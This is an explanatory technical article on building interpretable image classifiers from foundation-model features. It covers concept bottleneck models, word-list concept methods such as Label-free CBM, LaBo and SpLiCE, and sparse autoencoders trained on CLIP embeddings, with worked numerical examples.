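# Sparse dictionary features from foundation models as inputs to interpretable classifiers

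## Why do interpretable classifiers need better inputs than pixels?

An interpretable classifier sorts inputs into classes by a calculation that a person can follow from start to finish. The usual example is a sparse linear classifier, in which most of the weights are exactly zero. It multiplies each of a small number of inputs by a weight, adds up the results to give every class a score, and outputs the class with the highest score. Statisticians have long fitted such models to tables with columns such as age or blood pressure. In a photograph, the inputs are pixels, and a weight on a single pixel doesn't help a person understand the classification.

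Since about 2023, researchers have tried to get around this problem by taking the classifier's inputs from foundation models, which are large neural networks already trained on broad data. One approach scores each image against a list of words. Another trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns its own list of features, called a dictionary, from the foundation model's internal vectors. Researchers hope both approaches will produce concepts, meaning properties of the image that a person can recognise and name, such as "striped" or "has a fence".

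### A classifier small enough to read

Suppose a classifier uses three concept values, each between 0 and 1, to tell zebras, horses and tigers apart. The table below uses invented numbers. Each class column gives the weight and then the contribution, which is the value times the weight.

| Input | Value | Zebra | Horse | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 0.9 | 2.0 → 1.80 | −1.5 → −1.35 | 1.5 → 1.35 |
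| has hooves | 0.8 | 1.5 → 1.20 | 1.5 → 1.20 | −2.0 → −1.60 |
| orange coat | 0.1 | −1.0 → −0.10 | −0.5 → −0.05 | 2.0 → 0.20 |
| constant | | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| **score** | | **1.90** | **−0.20** | **−0.55** |

The score of class $c$ is $s_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{cj} a_j$, where $a_j$ is the value of concept $j$, $w_{cj}$ its weight for that class and $b_c$ the constant. Zebra gets the highest score. Hooves add 1.20 to both zebra and horse, so the stripes separate the two. A reader can also work out that setting "striped" to 0 would lower zebra to 0.10, raise horse to 1.15 and change the answer. This reasoning holds only if the 0.9 for "striped" actually measures stripes.

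The best-known defence of interpretable classifiers is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off, but limits this claim to structured data with "a good representation in terms of naturally meaningful features". On such data, after preprocessing, deep networks and random forests often do not perform significantly better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

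Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. A three-rule model that uses only age, sex and past offences has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. She also reproduces a five-line scoring system that predicts whether a released prisoner will be re-arrested within three years. Each line adds or subtracts one point based on the person's age or arrest record. The risk is 26.9% at zero points and 73.1% at two. She reports that in a project on electrical failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reworking the data brought significant improvements. This last case is the most relevant to images because the gain came from the variables.

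Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that simple, accurate models exist, though she presents it as a conjecture. Many models usually fit a finite dataset about equally well, and if this set of models (the "Rashomon set") is large enough, it probably contains a simple one.

Rudin takes a different view of images, writing that for computer vision "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense". A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the red value at row 40, column 112 may belong to a zebra's stripe in one picture and to the sky in the next. If the zebra moves ten pixels to the left, nearly every pixel's contribution to a weighted sum changes, though a person would describe the picture the same way. Recognising a stripe depends on relations among many pixels, and a weighted sum of single pixels has no terms for those relations. Rudin recommends interpretable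 networks for images instead of black boxes. These networks compare parts of a new image with prototypical parts of training images, for instance a bird's head with a typical head of that species. The research in this report instead keeps the weighted sum and replaces the pixels with other inputs.

### Paying people to name the inputs

The direct remedy is to have people choose the concepts and label the training images with them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this design its current name. A concept bottleneck model computes $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the image $x$ into concept values and $f$ predicts the class $\hat{y}$ from those values alone. A person can therefore correct a wrong concept value and see how the prediction changes.

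Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training fits $f$ on the true concept labels. Sequential training fits $g$ first, then fits $f$ on $g$'s predictions. Joint training fits both at once by minimizing a weighted sum of the class error and the concept errors.

In grading arthritis from knee x-rays, joint and sequential bottlenecks had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441, on a scale from 0 to 3). On photographs of 200 bird species, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5%, the joint bottleneck 19.9% and the sequential one 24.3%. The joint bottleneck's advantage over the sequential one needs careful interpretation, because joint training lets the concept values shift to suit the classes. The values can then carry information not described by their names, which is called information leakage.

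Good concepts can also save data. On the x-rays, a sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the training set to match the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues sketch why in a simple linear setting with $d$ raw inputs and $k$ concepts. As the training set grows, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, relative to that of a standard model, is at most

$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r},$$

where $r$ is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the target. With one concept per hundred inputs and $r = 0.1$, the bound comes to 0.1. So the gain is large when the concepts are few and clean, and in practice someone has to make them so.

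Labeling takes the most work. The x-ray collection has 36,369 images, and radiologists graded 18 features of the knee besides the overall severity. Koh and colleagues used only ten of these features, because the other eight were absent from at least 95% of the training images. For the birds, crowdworkers judged 312 attributes on each of 11,788 photographs, nearly 3.7 million judgements in all. Each judgement came from a single non-expert, and some called a belly red where others called it rufous.

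To clean this up, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, gave every photograph of the species the winning labels, and kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. Evaluations of concept bottlenecks still use this processed version, as *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out. As a result, the labels describe the species and only loosely match the individual photograph. A bird whose back is out of view still gets its species' back pattern, and a female gets the majority's colours even where the sexes differ.

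A classifier limited to a fixed list of concepts also cannot use a cue that is missing from the list. Koh and colleagues consider adding a side channel that runs straight from image to class, but correcting a concept then becomes less reliable, because the side channel may be using the same concept unseen. The bottleneck did best on arthritis, perhaps because doctors had written down the relevant variables long before anyone trained a network. Radiologists grade arthritis partly by looking at bone spurs and joint spacing. No such list exists for the thousand everyday categories of ImageNet, the standard image-classification benchmark.

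The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) lists the need for concept labels among the main limitations of these models. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) describes human annotation as tedious and costly.

### What a pretrained encoder provides

A pretrained network can supply inputs with less work. Its weights are left unchanged, so it is called a frozen encoder, written $\phi$. It is used only to turn each image $x$ into a vector $z = \phi(x)$, the image's embedding, which typically contains several hundred to a few thousand numbers.

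Much of the work on concepts uses the encoders of CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built at OpenAI. They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, using 500,000 search queries to get a broad spread of subjects. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 in their runs) and scores all $N \times N$ combinations of image and text. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ that of text $j$, both scaled to length one. The score is $s_{ij} = e^{t}\, u_i \cdot v_j$, the cosine similarity times a learned factor, and the loss is

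$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term is low when the model picks the right text for each image, and the second is low when it picks the right image for each text. Minimising the loss pulls true pairs together and pushes the $N^2 - N$ false pairs apart.

Afterwards a user can classify images without any training examples, by embedding the class names as text and choosing the name whose embedding is nearest to the image's. On ImageNet this method matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on 1.28 million labelled images.

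With labelled examples, a user can instead train a linear classifier directly on the embedding. This classifier, called a linear probe, is the usual accuracy reference for the methods that follow. Radford and colleagues found that probes on CLIP outperformed the best publicly available ImageNet model. As in the zebra table, each coordinate $z_j$ times its weight is a contribution, and the contributions sum to the score. The embedding therefore contains the information needed for classification in a form that a weighted sum can use, but its individual coordinates have no names.

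There is little reason to expect any single coordinate of a CLIP embedding to stand for a concept, because CLIP's loss contains only dot products between embeddings. Rotating all the image and text vectors by the same orthogonal matrix $Q$ leaves every dot product unchanged, since $(Qu)\cdot(Qv) = u \cdot v$. The last step of each encoder is a linear projection, which can absorb the rotation. A rotated CLIP would therefore perform equally well, but each of its coordinates would mean something different. The optimiser may still favour some directions over others, even though the loss does not.

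*Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes CLIP's embedding as dense and not directly interpretable. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a typical CLIP unit activates for unrelated objects such as cellphones and rulers. It scores each unit by how similar the images that activate it are. At CLIP's last layer, the best unit scored 0.01, while the best feature of a sparse autoencoder with the same number of units scored 0.57. In a user study of 1,000 questions, people agreed with the score's ranking 79% of the time.

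The score itself probably accounts for part of that gap. It rescales each unit's activations to between 0 and 1 and uses them to weight pairs of images. Because a raw coordinate has some value on every image, the score averages over almost all pairs. Even with a different metric, though, a variable that is never off would be hard to read as "striped".

Recent work on language models casts some doubt on the general claim that individual units are unreadable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in one type of layer are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide. In an essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, taken separately) in Qwen3-32B have one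 main job. Both results concern neurons that a non-linear function acts on separately, which gives individual coordinates a special status. CLIP's final embedding comes straight out of a linear projection, so the rotation argument still applies to it.

### Making the weighted sum short

A probe on 2,048 features gives each class 2,048 contributions, too many to read even if every one had a name. The standard cure is to penalise the weights during training. With embeddings or concept values $z_i$, labels $y_i$, and cross-entropy (CE) as the classification error, the sparse head minimises

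$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}(Wz_i + b,\; y_i) + \lambda\left[(1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2}\|W\|_2^2 + \alpha\|W\|_1\right].$$

The bracket is the elastic-net penalty. Its $\|W\|_1$ part adds up the absolute values of the weights and pulls each weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is. A weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless moving it would reduce the classification error at a rate greater than $\lambda\alpha$. The squared part pulls less as a weight shrinks, and tends to share weight among inputs that rise and fall together. Fitting the model for a series of decreasing values of $\lambda$ gives a series of classifiers, from one with all weights at zero to a dense one, and the user picks one of them. The inputs need a common scale first, or the penalty would favour inputs with large values.

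In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) replaced the final layer of a ResNet-50 with a sparse linear layer. Using 20 to 30 features per ImageNet class instead of 2,048 reduced accuracy from 74.03% to 72.24%. On a ten-class scene dataset, accuracy fell more, from 83.30% to 77.40%.

They also checked whether one could keep the dense classifier and read only its ten largest weights. On ImageNet, the dense classifier reached 58.46% accuracy with those ten features alone and 55.22% with only the remaining features, so the top ten left out much of what it used. The sparse classifier reached 69.78% with its top ten features and 10.84% with the rest.

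The shorter list of features helped people predict the classifier's behavior somewhat. Wong and colleagues showed annotators five of a class's features with their weights, withheld the name of the class, and asked which of three images the model would score highest. Annotators were right 63% of the time with the sparse classifier and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing. But sparsity only reduced the number of features and did not name them, so annotators had to rely on pictures made to represent them. Wong and colleagues concede that these pictures are often hard to interpret when they come from standard vision models.

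Early evidence suggested that named concepts are hard to recover from a trained network. Koh and colleagues used linear probes to predict bird attributes from the features of an ordinary species classifier. The average F1 score, which balances missed attributes against false alarms, was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the bottleneck models. They took this as a reason to train on the concepts directly when practitioners know them. However, that network had learned only from object categories and bird species. CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text, in which people mention details such as stripes and fences without being asked to label them. Can a model pretrained this way supply the concepts without anyone labeling them image by image?

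## How are concept inputs built from a list of words?

CLIP can score any image against any text, such as "four legs" or "a steering wheel". With a list of such phrases, it can replace human annotators, provided that the list covers what separates the classes and that CLIP's scores track what the phrases describe. Most methods get the list from a language model, but one uses the most common words in image captions.

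### Label-free CBM, step by step

Several later methods copy the procedure in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* by Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), which needs only training images with class labels. For each class, the researchers ask the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising it, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They include two sample answers in each prompt and run every prompt twice. For "scuba diver", GPT-3's answers included a wet suit, flippers and a diving tank.

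The raw list is noisy, so it goes through five filters. The table shows their effect for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship.

| Filter | Drops a concept if | Examples dropped | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (raw list) | | | 177 |
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Class names | its text similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85 | "a car", "truck driver" | 164 |
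| Duplicates | its text similarity to another concept exceeds 0.9 | "the ocean" (near "the sea") | 154 |
| Presence | its five highest CLIP scores average less than 0.25 | "passengers", "long legs" | 147 |
| Projection | its learned values agree poorly with CLIP's (below 0.45) | "a wheel", "a house" | 142 |

The class-name filter prevents circular explanations. Without any filters, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car". The unfiltered model was slightly more accurate (86.56% against 86.26%), so accuracy alone gives no reason to filter.

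The next step computes the concepts from a frozen encoder. This encoder need not be CLIP. For ImageNet, Oikarinen and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 and let CLIP act as its teacher. Let $P_{ij}$ be CLIP's similarity between training image $i$ and concept $j$. A matrix $W_c$ turns each embedding $\phi(x)$ into concept values $W_c\phi(x)$, and $q_j$ collects the values of concept $j$ over all training images. After shifting and scaling $q_j$ and the column $P_{:,j}$ to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (marked by bars), training minimises

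$$L(W_c) = -\sum_{j}\frac{\bar q_j^{\,3}\cdot \bar P_{:,j}^{\,3}}{\|\bar q_j^{\,3}\|_2\,\|\bar P_{:,j}^{\,3}\|_2},$$

where the cubes apply to each entry separately. An image three standard deviations above the mean enters as 27 and an image one above as 1, so the match depends mainly on the images with the most extreme CLIP scores. The cube makes a large difference. As a test, the researchers used the measure to name the output units of an ImageNet classifier, whose true names are the class names. The cubed version found the right name for 87.4% of the units and the plain cosine for 15.9%. No person has labelled a concept at any point, but CLIP's mistakes have become part of the training target.

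Finally, the method fits the elastic-net head from the previous section with $\alpha = 0.99$, choosing $\lambda$ so that each class has 25 to 35 non-zero weights. The ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts and about 4.5 million possible weights, of which 34,550 are non-zero. It reaches 71.95% accuracy, compared with 74.35% for an equally sparse head on the ResNet's unnamed features. The weights often look sensible. For example, "citrus fruit" counts towards both orange and lemon, while orange colours favour orange and yellow colours favour lemon.

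Crowdworkers judged whether each ImageNet concept's name fitted the ten images with the highest values for that concept. They agreed that it did in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for the ResNet's own units, which had automatically generated names. Four of the researchers rated a sample without knowing which model each unit came from, and were stricter than the crowdworkers about both models' units.

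### Other ways to choose and score the phrases

An earlier method represents each concept as a direction in the encoder's space. For a concept such as stripes, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, collect 50 pairs of images with and without the concept and fit a linear classifier that separates their embeddings. The concept's direction is the vector $c_j$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and an image $x$ with embedding $\phi(x)$ has the concept value $\phi(x)\cdot c_j / \|c_j\|^2$. The example images can come from a different dataset than the images to be classified. If the encoder is CLIP, the text embedding of "stripes" can replace the examples.

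Yuksekgonul and colleagues get the phrases from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday facts. They look up what each class has, what it is, what it is part of, what it is made of and which properties it has. This works for "cat" and "truck" but not for specialised names. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with ConceptNet in their own method, accuracy on the 200 bird species fell from 74.31% to 2.19%, because the graph has no information on names like "Groove billed Ani".

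Post-hoc CBM also has a hybrid version for incomplete concept lists. After the concept head is fitted, a second linear classifier uses the embedding directly to correct the remaining errors. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 60.0% to 69.1%, close to the 70.1% of a linear probe. However, no concept describes the part of the score that produces the gain, and the side channel that Koh and colleagues considered has the same drawback.

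LaBo, the method of Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) in *Language in a Bottle*, puts more effort into choosing among candidates. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences per class, and a smaller language model cuts them into phrases. From the candidates $S_y$ for class $y$, LaBo picks a set $C_y$ of up to 50 that scores well on

$$F(C_y) = \alpha\sum_{c\in C_y} D(c) + \beta\sum_{c_1\in S_y}\max_{c_2\in C_y}\cos(c_1,c_2).$$

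The first term is higher for phrases that single out a few classes. To compute $D(c)$, LaBo averages the phrase's CLIP similarity over each class's images, rescales the averages to sum to one, and takes their negative entropy. This is 0 if all the similarity falls on one class and $-\log N$ if it spreads evenly over $N$ classes. The second term is high when every rejected candidate closely resembles a chosen phrase. The function is submodular, meaning that a phrase adds less the more phrases the set already has. For such functions, adding the best remaining phrase one at a time produces a set whose score is within a constant factor of the best possible.

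LaBo uses CLIP's similarities directly as concept values. Its head is not sparse, because a softmax makes all the weights positive. Its elaborate concept selection helps mainly when data are scarce. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.03% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 59.24% when concepts were chosen at random from the same candidates. With all the training data, the averages were 85.71% and 85.06%.

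A sparse head uses the same short list of concepts for every image of a class, but a photograph of a dog's face may call for different concepts than one of a dog running. *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) therefore selects concepts separately for each image. The class score becomes $\sum_j w_{cj} z_j a_j$, where $a_j$ is CLIP's similarity for concept $j$ and $z_j$ is either 0 or 1. The probability that $z_j = 1$ is $\sigma(\phi(x)\cdot v_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $v_j$ is a learned vector. A penalty pulls these probabilities towards 0.0001.

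In one ImageNet example, about 217 of 4,505 concepts stayed on, still far more than a person would read. Training also fits $v_j$ to the class labels without comparing it with the text of the concept, so the switch for "striped" can turn off for reasons unrelated to stripes.

### SpLiCE: the vocabulary as dictionary

All these methods score each phrase separately. A photograph of a zebra scores high on "zebra", "stripes" and "safari", and the scores don't account for the overlap between them. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) score the words jointly by writing an image's embedding as a weighted sum of a few word embeddings. The vocabulary is the dictionary, and the weights are the concept values.

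The vocabulary does not depend on the task. It contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of images and text, after the removal of near-duplicates. Let $C$ be the matrix whose columns are the word embeddings, $z$ the image embedding and $w$ the vector of weights. SpLiCE looks for the shortest list of words that comes close enough to the image:

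$$\min_{w\ge 0}\|w\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad \cos(z, Cw)\ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

where $\|w\|_0$ counts the non-zero weights. Solving this exactly would mean searching through combinations of words, so Bhalla and colleagues solve a convex substitute:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\|Cw - z\|_2^2 + 2\lambda\|w\|_1.$$

The penalty is the same sum of absolute values that makes a classifier's head sparse. Here it applies to the concept values of a single image, and the solver runs separately for each image without training.

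Weights cannot be negative because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. A negative weight can't be read as a word's antonym either, because CLIP does not place antonyms in opposite directions. The average cosine similarity across 71 antonym pairs was 0.72, whereas vectors pointing in opposite directions would have −1. Allowing negative weights improved the reconstruction slightly, but the chosen words then matched human captions less well.

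Before decomposing an image into words, SpLiCE must correct for a gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings, which lie in two separate narrow cones. The cosine similarity averages about 0.3 between two random images or two random texts, but about zero between an image and a text. A non-negative sum of text embeddings stays in the text cone, so it can't reconstruct an image embedding. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image embedding from each image and the average word embedding from each word, then rescale everything to length one. To return to CLIP's space, they add the image average to the reconstruction and rescale again. The subtraction seems to remove little meaning, since decomposing the image average itself gave words such as "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which describe photographs in general.

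A small example with invented numbers shows how the words compete. Suppose embeddings have four coordinates, and the centred embedding of a zebra photograph is $z = (0.5, 0.7, 0.1, 0.5)$. The vocabulary has three words: "striped" is $(1,0,0,0)$, "horse" is $(0,1,0,0)$ and "grass" is $(0,0,1,0)$. Because these words are perpendicular, the best weight for each is its dot product with $z$ minus $\lambda$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the result is

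$$0.3\,\text{striped} + 0.5\,\text{horse} + 0\,\text{grass}.$$

"Grass" drops out because 0.1 is less than the penalty. The reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with $z$. Most of the shortfall comes from the fourth coordinate, which no word covers.

If we now add the word "zebra" at $(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$, its dot product with $z$ is 0.86, and the new solution contains only "zebra", with a weight of 0.66. Using one word incurs a smaller penalty than using two, and what remains of "striped" and "horse" is too small to overcome the penalty. The cosine is still 0.86, but "striped" no longer appears in the explanation.

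Something similar seems to happen with real images. Bhalla and colleagues found that nouns dominate SpLiCE's decompositions on every dataset they examined, and suggest that "lemon" is a shorter way to express "yellow" and "fruit". The word "lemon" makes a good caption but a less useful input for a classifier that has to recognise lemons. The results are more informative when no single word fits. SpLiCE decomposed ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers into "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". For monarch butterflies it returned "lilac flowers", and nearly half the validation images of that class contain purple flowers.

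The method works only if CLIP's embeddings are at least roughly additive. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and approximating the combined picture's embedding with a weighted sum of the two separate embeddings. The best weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average. The resulting sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the combined picture's embedding, so additivity holds only approximately.

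They recommend 10 to 30 words per image. With 20 to 35 words, replacing the embedding by its reconstruction changed accuracy without training examples as follows:

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 (everyday objects) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| VOC 2007 (objects) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A linear probe on CIFAR-100 scored 0.97 on the embeddings and 0.95 on the decompositions. The score stayed at 0.95 whether each image was decomposed into 3 words or 117, so this test is probably too easy to measure what the words leave out.

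The reconstructions are often no closer to the original embeddings than those from a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to parts of the embedding that carry no meaning, such as the effects of lighting or camera angle. Their ImageNet results suggest that missing words are another cause. Accuracy rose significantly when they added the class names to the vocabulary, which had lacked names such as "red-breasted merganser". But a class name used as a concept does not explain why the classifier chose that class, so Label-free CBM filters such concepts out.

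### What a word list gets wrong

A language model's description of a thing can include facts that don't show in a picture of it. Srivastava and colleagues point to "loud music" and "location" among Label-free CBM's concepts, and Label-free CBM's scene classifier also uses "good acoustics". LaBo's top three concepts for the water lily include its botanical family and its appearance in artworks, and those for the arctic tern include the countries where it breeds.

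None of the five filters tests whether a phrase describes something visible. The presence filter only requires that some images score high, and pictures of concert halls may well score high on "good acoustics" because people use the words together. The projection filter then checks that the new concept value agrees with CLIP. The resulting input probably responds to how a concert hall looks. It can help the classifier, but its name wrongly suggests that the classifier has used sound.

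Yang and colleagues had annotators judge LaBo's five highest-weighted concepts for a sample of classes from 11 datasets. The annotators marked 4.8% of the concepts as non-visual and 8.0% as nonsensical, and 10.2% contained words they didn't know. Srivastava and colleagues try to remove non-visual concepts by keeping only those that an object detector can locate in the training images.

Visible concepts that CLIP fails to detect seem to be a bigger problem. In the same study, annotators looked at the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for each concept and accepted only 14.1% of them as examples. Tiny, blurry images in some datasets explain part of this. LaBo's preference for distinctive phrases may also contribute, since the figure was 22.5% when it picked phrases at random. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is unreliable on specialised concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" that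 dermatologists look for in melanoma.

Filtering by CLIP's scores removes some of these concepts, but the classifier then can't use them. CIFAR-10 contains horses and deer, yet the presence filter dropped both "legs" and "long legs". Switching concepts on and off for each image can't help either because, as Panousis and colleagues acknowledge, a concept that is present but gets a similarity of zero contributes nothing to the decision.

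Other useful concepts are missing from the list. Oikarinen and colleagues found errors that no existing concept could have prevented, such as a barn spider classified as a European garden spider. They note that telling two species of snake apart may depend on fine patterns that are hard to put into words. Asking the language model for more concepts would not solve that problem.

### Label-free models in 2026

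*Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PS-CBM, which tries to avoid generating non-visual concepts by giving the multimodal model GPT-4o a few varied example images along with each class name. PS-CBM then merges phrases whose CLIP scores rise and fall together and assigns the merged phrase to all the classes involved, so that dogs and deer share "four legs". Over 11 datasets, it averaged 78.3% accuracy with 545 concepts, compared with 72.9% with 718 concepts for Label-free CBM.

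PS-CBM still relies on CLIP to filter its concepts, keeping a phrase only if its four highest CLIP scores within a class average at least 0.20. Raising this threshold to 0.30 left 145 concepts and cut accuracy to 57.55%. Zhao and colleagues report that PS-CBM's concepts have higher CLIP scores than those of four earlier methods on textures, satellite images and actions. They present this as evidence that the concepts fit the images better, but the evidence is weak because CLIP also selected the concepts.

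PS-CBM's training labels are also questionable. An image counts as showing a concept only if CLIP's score is high enough and GPT-4o listed the concept for that image's class. If GPT-4o didn't list "long tail" for cats, an image of a cat with a visible long tail is labeled zero for that concept. Like the majority-vote labels on the bird photographs, these labels partly describe the class instead of the image.

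*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original. It keeps the main prompts, most of the filters, the cubed cosine and the sparse head, and adds a second level with its own concepts and head. For this level, GPT-4 sorts ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 broad categories such as "dog". One extra loss encourages both levels to rely on the same image regions, and another penalises contradictory answers, such as "cat" with "golden retriever".

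This model reached 75.54% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.95% for Label-free CBM with the same ResNet-50 encoder. The longer concept list alone doesn't explain the gain, since Label-free CBM reached 72.09% with an equally long list. Fifty raters also found the two-level explanations more helpful for understanding a classification, rating them 3.39 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85.

Xie and colleagues stopped at two levels to avoid some non-visual concepts. A category like "animal" would bring in properties such as "alive" and "breathes", which an image can't show. Both 2026 models still take every concept from a language model's description of a class, so a snake's pattern that is hard to describe has no input of its own.

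## How does a sparse autoencoder find concepts without a word list?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from embeddings, without phrases or labels. Training searches for a set of directions that can be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild any embedding. The directions are named afterwards in a separate step. A pattern on a snake that nobody can describe could therefore become its own classifier input, if the embeddings capture it and it is common enough in the training images.

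### Encoder, decoder and penalty

The network has two layers. For an embedding $z$ it computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E z + b), \qquad \hat z = W_D a + c.$$

The encoder matrix $W_E$ has one row per feature. The dot product of row $j$ with the embedding $z$ measures how far $z$ points in that row's direction. Then $b$ shifts the result, and the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives the feature's activation $a_j$. The columns $d_j$ of the decoder matrix $W_D$ are called decoder vectors, and together they form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each decoder vector by the matching activation and adds up the results with a constant $c$.

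Training adjusts both matrices over many images to minimise

$$\|z-\hat z\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_j a_j.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the penalty on feature activations. Without the penalty, a network with twice as many features as coordinates could copy the embedding perfectly by giving each coordinate one feature for its positive values and one for its negative values. Those features would be as hard to interpret as the coordinates. The penalty discourages this copy because about half the features would be active on every image. Implementations usually fix the decoder vectors at length one, because otherwise the network could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

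SpLiCE minimises almost the same quantity, but with a fixed dictionary of words, and it needs a solver to find each image's activations. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary and, once trained, computes an image's activations with one matrix multiplication.

### Why there can be more features than dimensions

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan et al., 2024) learned 8,192 features from 1,024-dimensional CLIP embeddings. Only 1,024 directions in such a space can be perpendicular to one another, so many of the features must overlap. The usual justification for learning so many is the superposition hypothesis, which is that neural networks themselves store more features than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. The number of such directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. The drawback is interference, where an active feature makes overlapping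 ones look slightly active too.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

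*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example with three directions in a plane at 120° to each other. Each pair has a dot product of −0.5. The table shows the values an encoder computes if its rows are the same three directions.

| True feature values | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
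| 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.5, 0.2, −0.7 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When an image has only one of the three features, ReLU removes the interference and the reading is exact. When it has two, both readings are too low. When it has all three, the vectors cancel, so the embedding is the same as for an image with none of them.

Superposition therefore works only if features rarely appear together. Shi and colleagues calculate how much this matters for two features that share one dimension but point in opposite directions. If each feature appears independently in 5% of images, both appear in 0.25% of images, and a ReLU decoder recovers about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout recovers 50%, however rare the features are.

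All of this has been shown in toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what carries over to real ones. The method also assumes that a concept is a straight direction with a single strength. Some language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a sparse autoencoder can only approximate a curve by cutting it into pieces. In images, properties such as the angle from which a car is photographed might cause the same problem.

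The researcher sets the number of features in a dictionary before training, so that number doesn't show how many features an encoder uses. Shi and colleagues stress that it counts the features the researcher fitted.

### No term for human meaning

The loss contains a reconstruction error and a penalty on activations. Neither measures whether a person could recognise what a feature responds to. Rao and colleagues write that sparsity "does of course not guarantee" interpretable features, though they find that many are.

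Training might find concepts because, if photographs are made of recurring things such as stripes, fences and snow, giving each its own feature keeps the penalty for describing them small. But the description with the smallest penalty is not always the one a person would choose. In the SpLiCE example, "zebra" displaced "striped" and "horse" because one word incurred a smaller penalty than two. For the same reason, training a dictionary can produce a "zebra" feature alongside a "striped" feature that responds to shirts and tigers but not to zebras. Researchers call this absorption. Anyone who looked only at the shirts and tigers would name the second feature "striped" and be puzzled when the classifier's "striped" input is off for a zebra.

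Minimising reconstruction error also favours features for whatever varies most in the embeddings, whether or not it matters. In a language model described by Shi and colleagues, an ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 features for a cluster around one high-variance direction, although disrupting that direction barely changed the model's output. A version trained to preserve the output used two features for that cluster.

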